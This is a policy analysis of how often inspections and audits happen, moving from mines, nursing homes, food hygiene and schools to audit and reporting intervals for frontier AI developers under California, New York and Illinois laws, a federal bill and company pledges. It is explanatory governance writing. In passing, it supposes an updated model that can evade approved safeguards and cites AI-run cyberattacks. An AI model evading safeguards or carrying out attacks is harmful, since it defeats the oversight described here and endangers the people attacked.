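Southern West Virginia had the fewest inspectors for its workload, but staffing does not explain all the differences. Western Kentucky and the Midwestern district had the same ratio of inspectors to machines, yet one missed no inspections and the other missed them at a third of its mines. Districts that fell behind were supposed to get help from inspectors in other districts, but headquarters could not show that it had used their quarterly reports to move staff.

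MSHA, the mine inspectorate, objected that 70 per cent of the missed inspections were at mines that were inactive, abandoned, not producing or working only intermittently. The inspector general replied that 105 of the 147 were at mines that were active throughout the inspection period.

Nursing home inspections fell behind schedule when a shortage of inspectors coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. The federal government suspended regular inspections in March 2020, and by June 2020, 8 per cent of homes had gone at least 16 months without one, exceeding the 15-month limit. The backlog kept growing after the suspension ended in August, according to *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021), by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

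Skilled Nursing News' *71% of nursing homes have gone 16 months without standard survey* (2021) reported that the share of homes without a regular inspection in that time had reached 71 per cent nationally by the end of May 2021, and ranged from 22 to 96 per cent between states. The worst-affected state had completed eight regular inspections among 209 homes. California had completed 146 and left 1,037 homes without one. The suspension of regular inspections applied to the whole country, so it cannot by itself explain such different backlogs. States made many more infection-control inspections during this period, but these had a narrower purpose.

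The backlog has since shrunk. In the 15 months to May 2026, 87 per cent of homes had a regular inspection, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*. Another 10 per cent had their last regular inspection between January 2024 and February 2025, and 3 per cent had theirs before January 2024. That 3 per cent is some 450 of the country's roughly 15,000 homes, all of which had waited well over two years.

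In fiscal year 2023, federal officials told states to halve their overdue inspections, and 20 of the 34 states with enough overdue inspections to be scored did so, according to McKnight's. In one state, auditors found that inspections were 20 months apart on average and that more than a quarter of homes had not been inspected in at least two years, News From The States reported. Inspectors there also responded late to complaints, including one that called for a visit within three days but waited 215 days. The reasons given were the pandemic backlog, hiring freezes and staff losses.

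Many states have hired contractors to catch up on inspections. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026) found that CMS, the federal agency responsible, could not easily tell which inspections contractors had done and did not check whether states were supervising the contractors properly. Some of the same contractors also do the federal inspections that check the states' work. A state can therefore reduce its backlog without anyone knowing whether the extra inspections are as good as the old ones.

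### Similar sites in different categories

Inspectors can also visit similar sites at different rates because local offices classify them differently. A surface mine with "active" status is due two inspections a year, for example, while one with "intermittent" status is due only one. In 2010, MSHA defined an active metal or nonmetal mine as one that "operates on a full-time basis". Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Must More Consistently Determine the Number of Required Inspections* (2011) found that districts had made up their own tests:

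- The Southeastern district counted a mine as active if it reported any working hours in a quarter.
- The Rocky Mountain district required at least 520 hours a quarter.
- The North Central district looked for consistent numbers of hours and employees.

These differences affected how often inspectors came. One Southeastern mine that reported about 5,100 hours of work in the year was due two inspections, while a North Central mine that reported about 8,800 hours was due only one.

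The inspector general had received four written complaints, some alleging that officials were deliberately misclassifying mines to reduce their workload. The audit found no evidence of this, but MSHA did not require inspectors to justify a change in a mine's status or supervisors to approve it. An official who gave in to a mine owner or wanted less work would have left little trace. Local pressure may therefore cause uneven inspection, but these audits do not document a case of it.

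Vague rules also hid missed inspections. MSHA had reported a shortfall every year from 1977 to 2007. In October 2007 it began a "100 Percent Plan", using overtime and temporary transfers of inspectors, and it reported no shortfall in each of the next three years. In 2010, however, 732 of 13,081 metal and nonmetal mines, or 5.6 per cent, received only an "attempted inspection". Usually an inspector had arrived without notice and found nobody there. Inspectors often came back later, but MSHA did not require them to, and an attempt could cancel the inspection that was due.

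The same practice continued for another decade. Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 required inspections between fiscal years 2018 and 2021, about one for every 50 inspections it recorded, although it had reported completing all or nearly all required inspections. In 982 cases, MSHA had substituted a visit to an idle mine for the inspection. In another 598, it had recorded a full inspection but logged either no time at the mine or less than an hour of work, when a full inspection there often took 8 to 40 hours. MSHA disagreed about the idle mines, arguing that an attempted inspection could replace a completed one.

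MSHA's attempts to define a mine's status more clearly did not last. After the 2011 audit, it based status mainly on reported hours, which anyone could check. In 2014 it began to define "temporarily idle" mines, which need no inspections, by the kind of work done there. An inspector had to visit to confirm that the only activity was something like a security check. Inspectors never visited 143 of the 291 mines that kept this status throughout the four years.

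Misclassification matters most when it removes a site from the inspection schedule altogether. Between 2018 and 2021, 57 mines listed as abandoned reported more than 195,000 hours of work. Mines whose official status required no inspections also had 92 reported accidents or injuries, some of them fatal.

### Low-risk sites at the back of the queue

British food inspectors have a backlog mainly because they put the riskiest businesses first. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Food Law Codes of Practice tie the frequency of local authorities' hygiene checks to a risk rating from A, the highest, to E. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) monitors how well authorities keep up. *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026), a paper for the FSA's board, gives the share of due checks that were outstanding in April 2026.

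| Risk rating | England | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| B | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| C | 11.8% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| D | 27.2% | 37.9% | 21.2% |
| E | 48.8% | 70.4% | 34.8% |
| All | 30.6% | 39.2% | 20.8% |

Sensible targeting would produce the increase from A to E when there are too few inspectors. Differences between nations within the same rating are harder to justify. An E-rated café in Wales was twice as likely to have an overdue check as one in Northern Ireland.

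A simple shortage of staff does not explain this. From the FSA's figures, Wales had fewer due checks per hygiene officer in post (about 81) than Northern Ireland (about 95) or England (about 119). Welsh officers may have more other duties, or their checks may take longer.

There are also differences within each nation. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) had 83 open cases against English authorities over their food hygiene work, and none in Wales or Northern Ireland. Some of the English cases may reflect stricter monitoring, since the FSA raised its performance thresholds from October 2025.

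The backlog at E-rated businesses was 27 per cent in April 2020, 74 per cent in April 2024 and 50 per cent in April 2026. Over the past five years, the share of businesses with a satisfactory hygiene rating or better stayed at 97 per cent. Because a business keeps its old rating until its next inspection, the steady share could mean either that the missed checks did little harm or that it does not yet reflect a decline at businesses inspectors had stopped visiting. Another 36,000 businesses, about 6 per cent of the total, had no rating yet, and nobody knows how risky they are.

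### Exemption after good results

In 2012 the British government exempted primary and secondary schools in England rated "outstanding", the top grade, from routine inspections. It wanted to reduce the burden of inspection and give successful schools more freedom. The exemption lasted until 2020, but Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit if it had concerns, for example because of complaints or poor exam results.

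Ofsted did not inspect about 1,400 of these schools at all in those eight years, according to its *A return to inspection* (2022). When the exemption ended, 43 per cent of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection. Many had changed head teacher in the meantime.

Once graded inspections resumed, most of the schools lost their top grade. The figures for the second and third years come from Schools Week's *Schools keeping top Ofsted grade almost doubled last year* and cover all previously outstanding schools, most of which had been exempt.

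| School year | Schools inspected | Kept the "outstanding" grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 371 | 17% |
| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% |

About 30 per cent of schools kept the grade over the three years. In the first year, 62 per cent dropped one level to "good" and 21 per cent fell further.

The first schools inspected may not have been typical, because Ofsted started with those that had waited longest. On average, their last graded inspection had been more than 13 years earlier, which left more time for decline. Nearly three quarters were primary schools, which kept the grade less often than secondary schools did. Whittaker reports in *More outstanding schools keep top Ofsted grade* that when results later improved, Ofsted saw "no clear reason" for the change. Heads of schools that lost the grade early complained of unfair treatment.

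A lower grade also does not prove that a school got worse during the exemption. Ofsted had changed its criteria, and 82 per cent of the exempt schools had not been inspected under either of its two most recent frameworks. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, argued that inspections had become tougher for primary schools. A school could therefore lose its grade without changing. The long gap was still harmful in one respect, because parents were relying on a grade that nobody had checked for a decade or more.

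The exemption depended on Ofsted spotting declining schools from data and complaints. Ofsted reported that it inspected 392 exempt schools in 2018/19 because of concerns about decline, and that only 16 per cent stayed outstanding. The schools inspected in 2021/22 had been through many of the same risk assessments without raising enough concern for a visit, yet only 17 per cent of them kept the grade. If the assessments had worked well, these schools should have done much better than the ones Ofsted was worried about. The comparison is rough because the criteria changed, but it gives little support for replacing visits with a review of data.

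### What a fixed interval makes visible

Mine and nursing-home inspectors failed to inspect as often as the law required. A fixed interval therefore does not guarantee inspections. It also needs enough staff and someone to enforce it.

| Regime | Required interval | Checks missed | Variation between places | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground coal mines, 2006 | Four a year | At least one at 15% of mines | 0–52% of mines, by district | Too few inspectors; poor monitoring by headquarters |
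| Metal and nonmetal mines, 2010 | Four a year underground, two at the surface | 5.6% of mines had only an attempted inspection | Districts defined "active" differently | Vague definitions; lenient counting rules |
| Nursing homes, 2021 | At most 15 months | 71% of homes had waited at least 16 months | 22–96% of homes, by state | Pandemic suspension; staff shortages |
| Food hygiene, 2026 | Depends on risk rating | 31% of due checks | 21–39% of due checks, by nation | Pandemic backlog; limited staff; many new businesses |
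| Outstanding schools, 2012–2020 | None | None overdue, but about 1,400 schools had no inspection in eight years | One rule for all of England | Exemption after good results |

But because the law set a number of inspections, auditors could count the shortfall and show where it was. MSHA hired more than 270 trainees after July 2006 and began moving inspectors to the districts that lacked them. The law set no such number for the English schools, so a school could go 13 years without a graded inspection and not be overdue for one. As a result, the problem came fully to light only after the government changed the rule.

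Counting inspections also requires reliable records. In 2026 the FSA could not publish reliable figures on food standards checks, which cover matters such as labelling, for England and Northern Ireland. Local authorities there had just moved to a more flexible, intelligence-led system, and almost all their detailed returns failed the first automated tests. Some returns gave the date of the move as the date of a business's last inspection. Flexible scheduling did not cause these errors, but officials need accurate inspection dates to show that they are using their flexibility well.

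### How to tell neglect from good targeting

Unequal inspection rates may be fair, because some areas have more dangerous sites than others. Comparing the rates for sites with the same risk in different areas would help show whether they are fair.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 chemical plants. National policy calls for two visits a year to each high-risk plant and one visit every two years to each low-risk plant. North has 60 high-risk plants and South has 20. The table shows the average number of visits per plant in each of two years.

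| | High-risk plants | Low-risk plants | All plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, first year | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| South, first year | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| North, second year | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| South, second year | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

In the first year, plants with the same risk get the same number of visits, even though inspectors visit the average plant in North almost twice as often as the average plant in South. In the second year, the government gives each district enough staff for 100 visits. The averages are now equal, but a high-risk plant in North gets fewer visits than an identical plant in South, and South has enough staff for extra visits to safe plants.

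The government could correct this without hiring anyone. The two districts have 80 high-risk plants between them, which need 160 visits a year. That leaves 40 of the 200 visits for the 120 low-risk plants, or one visit each every three years. Plants with the same risk would then be inspected equally often in both districts.

The comparison fails if the districts assess risk differently. Suppose North wrongly labels 30 of its 60 high-risk plants as low-risk. North could visit every plant as often as its label requires and appear to treat its plants as South would. But those 30 plants would get one visit in two years while identical plants in South got four. Auditors should therefore compare plants using facts that the local office did not decide, such as the quantity of chemicals on site. The 2011 mine audit did this when it compared mines by their working hours instead of their official status.

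Rates can also mislead when a district has few mines. In the coal district covering Alabama and nearby states, inspectors missed a single inspection at one of the ten underground mines. The share of mines with a missed inspection was therefore 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in eastern Kentucky, but one more visit would have cut it to zero.

Sometimes inspectors have a good reason to depart from the risk score, as the pollution officers in Gujarat seem to have had when they visited plants that were dirtier than their files suggested. North's inspectors may visit some high-risk plants less often because they know those plants have replaced their old equipment. Auditors can test this by randomly selecting some of these plants, along with plants in South that have the same risk score, and sending one outside team to inspect them all. If the team finds more violations in North, the local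 inspectors were wrong to visit those plants less often. Using separate teams could produce the same difference if one was stricter than the other.

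## How often must frontier AI developers be audited under current laws, bills and pledges?

Three American states have comprehensive laws on frontier AI, but none yet requires an audit. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California and New York rely on reports that developers write themselves. A bill in Congress would require an annual audit of large developers and at least two further reports a year on the largest. Nobody can yet count missed audits the way official reviewers did for mines and nursing homes, but the wording of these laws already largely determines who will control the audit dates.

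### Reports in California and New York

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is in force. It applies to companies that train, or intend to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people, and review the framework at least once a year.

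The developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess these risks. The law sets no interval for these assessments, but the developer must comply with any interval it sets in its framework. If it commits to having an outside firm test its safeguards every 12 months, it must do so for as long as that commitment stays in the framework. It can change the interval to 24 months without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer therefore controls the schedule, and the main safeguard is that the public can see when the developer sets or changes it.

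Some events trigger a report but not an audit. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

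New York's RAISE Act does not require annual audits either, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Accounts of the Act can conflict because some may describe versions from before the state changed it. New York aligned its bill with California's law a few months after California acted, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

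Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws. All generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois has added independent verification.

### One audit a year in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. Many of its core duties come from California's and New York's laws, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and its $500 million threshold matches California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState expects the delay to give auditors time to build the necessary expertise.

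A large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the threshold, whichever is later. The Act does not define "annually" or set a maximum gap between audits. If the word means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, 23 months later. The rules for American mines and accounting firms allow similar gaps. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

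The Act does not specify what period an audit must cover. An auditor could examine the developer's conduct over the whole year or concentrate on its procedures at the time of the visit. The choice matters because the developer hires the auditor and can arrange the date, and staff can prepare more easily for an audit covering a few weeks than for one covering the whole year.

The first auditors under Illinois law may have little to examine, because a developer's duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day. An auditor who began work that January would have only a few days of compliance with the Illinois rule to review, although most of these companies should already have a framework under California's law.

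The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test each new model for one week before release. If it runs every test on time, it can pass the audit even if a week is too short to find dangerous abilities. More frequent audits would not correct this, because each one would check the developer against the same promise.

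No event triggers an extra audit. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires, but the next audit could still be almost a year away. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which receives these reports, has no power under the audit clause to order another audit or shorten the interval.

The Agency does have some influence over how often audits occur, through a clause on federal rules. It must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that meets several conditions, including independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal rules instead, and it violates the Illinois Act if it fails to meet them. If a federal law required an audit every 18 months, the Agency would have to decide whether that was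 "substantially equivalent" to an annual audit, and so, in effect, whether developers could be audited less often.

### Who sets the "reasonable schedule"?

Developers can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. They have to publish the reports described above only when they release a model, so the three American texts also require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. All three texts allow another interval, but they differ on who chooses it.

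In California, the summaries are due every three months or "pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". To switch to another schedule, such as once a year, the developer has to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. It does not need the office's agreement, and the office has no express power to refuse.

Its schedule must still be reasonable, but the law does not define "reasonable." The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties and could presumably argue in court that a yearly summary is too infrequent for a company that changes its models every few weeks. The state would have to raise that objection, and the developer could follow its own schedule in the meantime.

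Illinois lawmakers used almost the same clause but added a reference to the Agency's agreement at the end. The developer specifies the other schedule and must inform both the Agency and the attorney general in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the Agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. If the schedule needs its agreement, the Agency can refuse a yearly one, and the developer has to keep reporting every three months. Otherwise, a developer could start with a yearly schedule without the Agency's approval.

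The law firm Clark Hill reads the clause as requiring the Agency to accept the schedule. This reading makes more sense, since lawmakers had little reason to give the Agency a say over later updates but not over the schedule. However, the words about agreement directly follow "written updates", and courts often apply a closing phrase to the words nearest it. The Agency could reduce the doubt by publishing its interpretation, though a court might disagree. The clause also sets no deadline for the Agency to answer a developer, and does not settle whether silence counts as consent.

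The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), avoids this ambiguity. A developer may propose another reasonable schedule in writing, but the three-month interval applies until an official in the Department of Commerce agrees to the change. This gives the developer a reason to explain promptly why a different interval suits its work.

The interval between summaries affects how quickly officials learn of a problem. If a developer includes each new risk in its next summary, officials wait an average of a month and a half under a three-month schedule and six months under a yearly one.

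A strict schedule for summaries may not produce new assessments. California and Illinois require a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which seems to let the developer decide how often to make one. A company that assessed its internal models once a year could have nothing new to send in the other three quarters. The federal bill calls for a summary of "an assessment" in each period, which suggests that the developer must make one each time, though this reading depends on a single word.

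Illinois legislators had considered a simpler rule in a separate bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days, and its official synopsis contains no alternative schedule. The bill would also have required an audit at least once every calendar year.

### What "ongoing assessment" means in the federal bill

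Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill comes from one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill has two tiers of audited party, based on revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

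| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | An annual audit, and a report on its safeguards at least every six months |

Because the bill counts spending, it covers companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on its models but earned only $80 million over three years would need an annual audit under the bill but none in Illinois. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post named in the bill, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them could exempt some companies from audits, but no sooner than 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final rule.

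In the annual audit, as in Illinois, a third party checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The six-monthly report comes from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. The IVO must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. For the hypothetical company that tests each model for a week, the auditor would check that it ran the tests, and the IVO would have to consider whether a week was enough.

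A very large developer must retain an IVO for "ongoing assessment". The IVO decides how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing, but it must report at least every six months. Each report must state the period it covers, which the Illinois Act does not require. The IVO can ask for records, systems and staff interviews whenever it reasonably needs them, and the developer must provide them in good time. The bill does not require the IVO to have staff at the company every day or to make a minimum number of visits.

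Between regular reports, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days if new information, new abilities or changes to a model convince it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It must do the same if corrective measures it recommended are no longer enough, or if the developer's earlier statements have become inaccurate or misleading. The bill gives the developer less time to respond to supplemental reports than to regular ones.

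| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO what it will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives its opinion of those measures | Within another 7 days | Within another 7 days |
| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of the report | Within 21 days of the report |

Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards on 1 March and concludes on 10 April that an updated model can evade them. The IVO must file a supplemental report by 17 April, and if it files that day, the developer must respond to the Under Secretary by 8 May. On the regular schedule alone, the next report might not have come until 1 September. If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use.

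The seven-day period begins only when the IVO reaches its conclusion. If an IVO stopped monitoring between regular reports, it would reach no conclusion that required a supplemental report, and the assessment would in practice be a check every six months rather than ongoing. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting minimum monitoring requirements in the regulations.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, to see whether the developer has corrected a fault, or to monitor a significant change in risk. The bill's examples of such changes are critical safety incidents and substantial modifications. An incident would not guarantee an extra assessment, because the federal power is discretionary, but in Illinois an incident leads only to a report.

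The bill also defines an incident more broadly. In California and Illinois, the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The bill would count any unauthorized access to the weights, even if no one is hurt. Officials could therefore learn of a theft and order an assessment before anyone used the stolen model to cause harm.

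### When the checks would begin

The bill would take some time to produce its first IVO report. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June 2027 to write the rules for licensing IVOs, and large developers would have to hire their first auditors by 1 January 2028. If the first IVO able to take on a client were licensed at the start of 2028, very large developers would have until the start of 2029 to hire one. Their first regular IVO reports would probably arrive by the middle of that year.

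If the government licensed no IVO able to take on a client, the one-year period would never start. This protects developers from a duty they could not fulfil, but slow licensing or a shortage of qualified applicants could postpone the assessments indefinitely. The bill would require GAO to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

A federal law could also displace Illinois's audits before they became routine. BillTrack50 summarises the federal bill as overriding state laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. If Congress passed such a clause, the federal audit interval would matter far more than Illinois's.

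### Who may audit, and who chooses the auditor

Illinois will not license auditors. The developer must choose a third party with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer can hire someone else the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

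Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation seeking to become an IVO would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the tests and other methods it meant to use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers corrected faults, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

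The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence, used methods that had become obsolete, or verified a model that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the IVO would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO a reason to report a weakness early instead of waiting for the next regular report.

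The very large developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill lets the IVO decide how often to report. A developer that disliked scrutiny could hire an IVO that reports less often, and an IVO that wanted more clients might report less often to attract them. In Gujarat, private auditors reported more truthfully after a reform made them less dependent on the plants they audited. The bill does not reduce an IVO's dependence on the developer in the same way, though the licensing rules must address conflicts of interest and the sources of an IVO's funding.

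Discretion is still better balanced than in Illinois. Congress would set the maximum interval at six months, and the IVO could choose a shorter one. The Under Secretary could regulate the frequency more tightly and order extra assessments. The developer would influence the schedule mainly by choosing the IVO.

### What a missed audit would cost

The version of Illinois's SB 315 that passed the state Senate sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a developer that fails to have its annual audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. A company that skipped three annual audits would face at most $7 million in penalties, if each missed audit counted as one violation.

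The federal bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer that hired its auditor 60 days late could therefore face a penalty of up to $60 million. In Illinois, the maximum for the same delay, if it were a first violation, would probably be $1 million, because the Senate's text does not multiply this penalty by the day. Because a daily penalty keeps growing, it gives a late developer more reason to hurry than a fixed one does. Under the federal bill, federal courts could also order the developer to comply, and state attorneys general who had opted into the scheme could bring cases.

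These fines apply when a developer fails to hire an auditor or an IVO. The bill's list of developer violations does not include an IVO's delay in delivering a six-monthly report. The main sanction for that delay is that the IVO could lose its licence, which may be too severe for a report that is two weeks late, especially if only a few IVOs exist. If the IVO lost its licence, the developer would need a new one, and officials might hesitate to leave a major AI company without any assessor. American nursing-home regulators faced a similar problem when they could not easily close a home whose certificate had expired.

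### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Promising to appoint an auditor does not by itself set how often the auditor will report. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that postponed an audit would face no penalty under it.

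Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, has relied partly on Risk Reports since a revision in February 2026. A company's report on its own risks is not an audit, however often it is published. The company can also change the policy, and Semafor reported that the February revision dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

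In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Permanently embedded evaluators do not have to wait for the next audit, but their usefulness depends on what they may see and whom they may tell. They can also miss problems, as NRC inspectors did at Davis-Besse, where they were on site throughout the years of corrosion but did not recognise what the warning signs meant.

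A company could make such promises legally binding by putting them in its published framework, which California requires it to follow. To weaken a promise, it would then have to change the framework and, if the change was material, explain why.

| Text and status | Who is covered | Regular check | Who may change the interval | What triggers an extra audit | If a check is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
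| **In force:** California SB 53 | Large developers, with revenue over $500 million a year | No audit; the developer reviews its framework yearly | The developer, for any outside assessment it promises in its framework | Nothing | Possible civil penalty if the developer breaks its own framework |
| **Not yet applicable:** New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | No annual audit | – | – | – |
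| **Not yet applicable:** Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers, with revenue over $500 million a year | One audit a year | The legislature; the Agency may recognise equivalent federal audits | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, in the Senate's text |
| **Bill:** FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | One audit a year | Congress | Nothing | Up to $1 million a day |
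| **Bill:** FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | One audit a year, and an IVO report at least every six months | The IVO may report more often; the Under Secretary may regulate the frequency | An IVO's finding that its earlier conclusions no longer hold; an order from the Under Secretary | Up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor or IVO; an IVO that reports late may lose its licence |
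| **Promise:** White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor | – | – | No legal penalty under the accord |
| **Promise:** embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders working within the company | The companies | – | No legal penalty under the pledge |

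## What audit timing suits a developer whose systems change within weeks?

An annual audit, like the one Illinois will require, describes a developer as it was when the auditor visited. Six months later, a frontier AI developer may have replaced the model the auditor tested, changed the software around it and given it access to new tools, whereas a mine may look much the same. Most proposals for auditing these companies therefore combine several kinds of timing, and they differ mainly over who should do the checking.

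### Matching each check to the speed of change

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that outside auditors examine the parts of an AI company that change more slowly (governance, safety culture and plans for handling incidents) once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's responses and settings, and alert people when something departed from what the auditors had approved.

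Certificates that lapse when the conditions they depend on change, as well as when their term ends, would suit a developer whose systems change within weeks. Each certificate would name those conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings. Suppose an auditor certifies that a model will not help with cyberattacks, on condition that a filter screens every request. If the developer turns off the filter for some customers in March, the certificate stops covering that use immediately, even if the next audit is in November. This works only if the auditor finds out that the filter was turned off.

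*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to internal auditors, who report to a company's board, not to the managers whose work they check. The paper compares four kinds of timing.

| Timing | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable technical systems | Findings can be out of date for months |
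| Half-yearly or quarterly | The highest risks, or follow-up after a serious incident | Heavy load on the teams under audit; rare in other industries |
| Ad hoc | Unexpected events | Takes 6–8 weeks and gives only limited assurance |
| Continuous | Logs, access controls and other signals that software can read | Expensive, and somebody has to check the software |

They judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance last longest, but they can be misleading on their own. The credit agency Equifax had written policies for managing such risks before hackers broke into it in 2017, but it still failed to fix known weaknesses in its software.

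Internal auditors can follow a company all year and already work within its security system. But the company employs them, as Chevron employed the inspectors who could not persuade managers to replace a corroded pipe. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to provide credible assurance by itself.

### How old would the findings be?

Gomez and colleagues cite roughly one major model release every 110 days. Suppose a developer keeps to that pace and releases models on 1 February, 22 May, 9 September and 28 December. The table assumes that each audit takes one day, covers the newest model and produces its findings immediately.

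| | Annual | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit dates | 1 January | 1 January, 1 July | 1 January, 1 April, 1 July, 1 October |
| Releases between audits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average wait between a release and the next audit | 169 days | 77 days | 31 days |
| Average age of the latest findings | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Days in the year when auditors have examined the newest model | 31 | 101 | 240 |

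Quarterly audits require four times as many visits as annual ones and still leave the newest model unexamined for a third of the year. Four reviews held just before the releases would remove that gap. An event-based schedule therefore covers models better than a calendar-based one with the same number of visits.

Real audits are slower than those in the table. If the auditors need six weeks to report, the findings of a quarterly audit are about three months old on average, almost twice the figure shown. If the developer also made a smaller update to its model on the 15th of every month, even quarterly audits would have covered the current version for only 56 days of the year.

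But release dates are a poor guide to some risks. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger may come from people outside the company. Gomez and colleagues describe how quickly that outside danger can grow. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan that a board approved that summer could have been out of date by winter, even without a new release.

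### Officials who stay

Continuous supervision avoids some of these gaps by giving officials standing access to a company. The NRC's resident inspectors have offices at the nuclear plants they oversee, so they can observe how the operator runs the plant. Supervisors of large American banks rely more on documents and meetings. They spend most of their time reading the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, but they also meet managers regularly and sometimes investigate one subject in depth.

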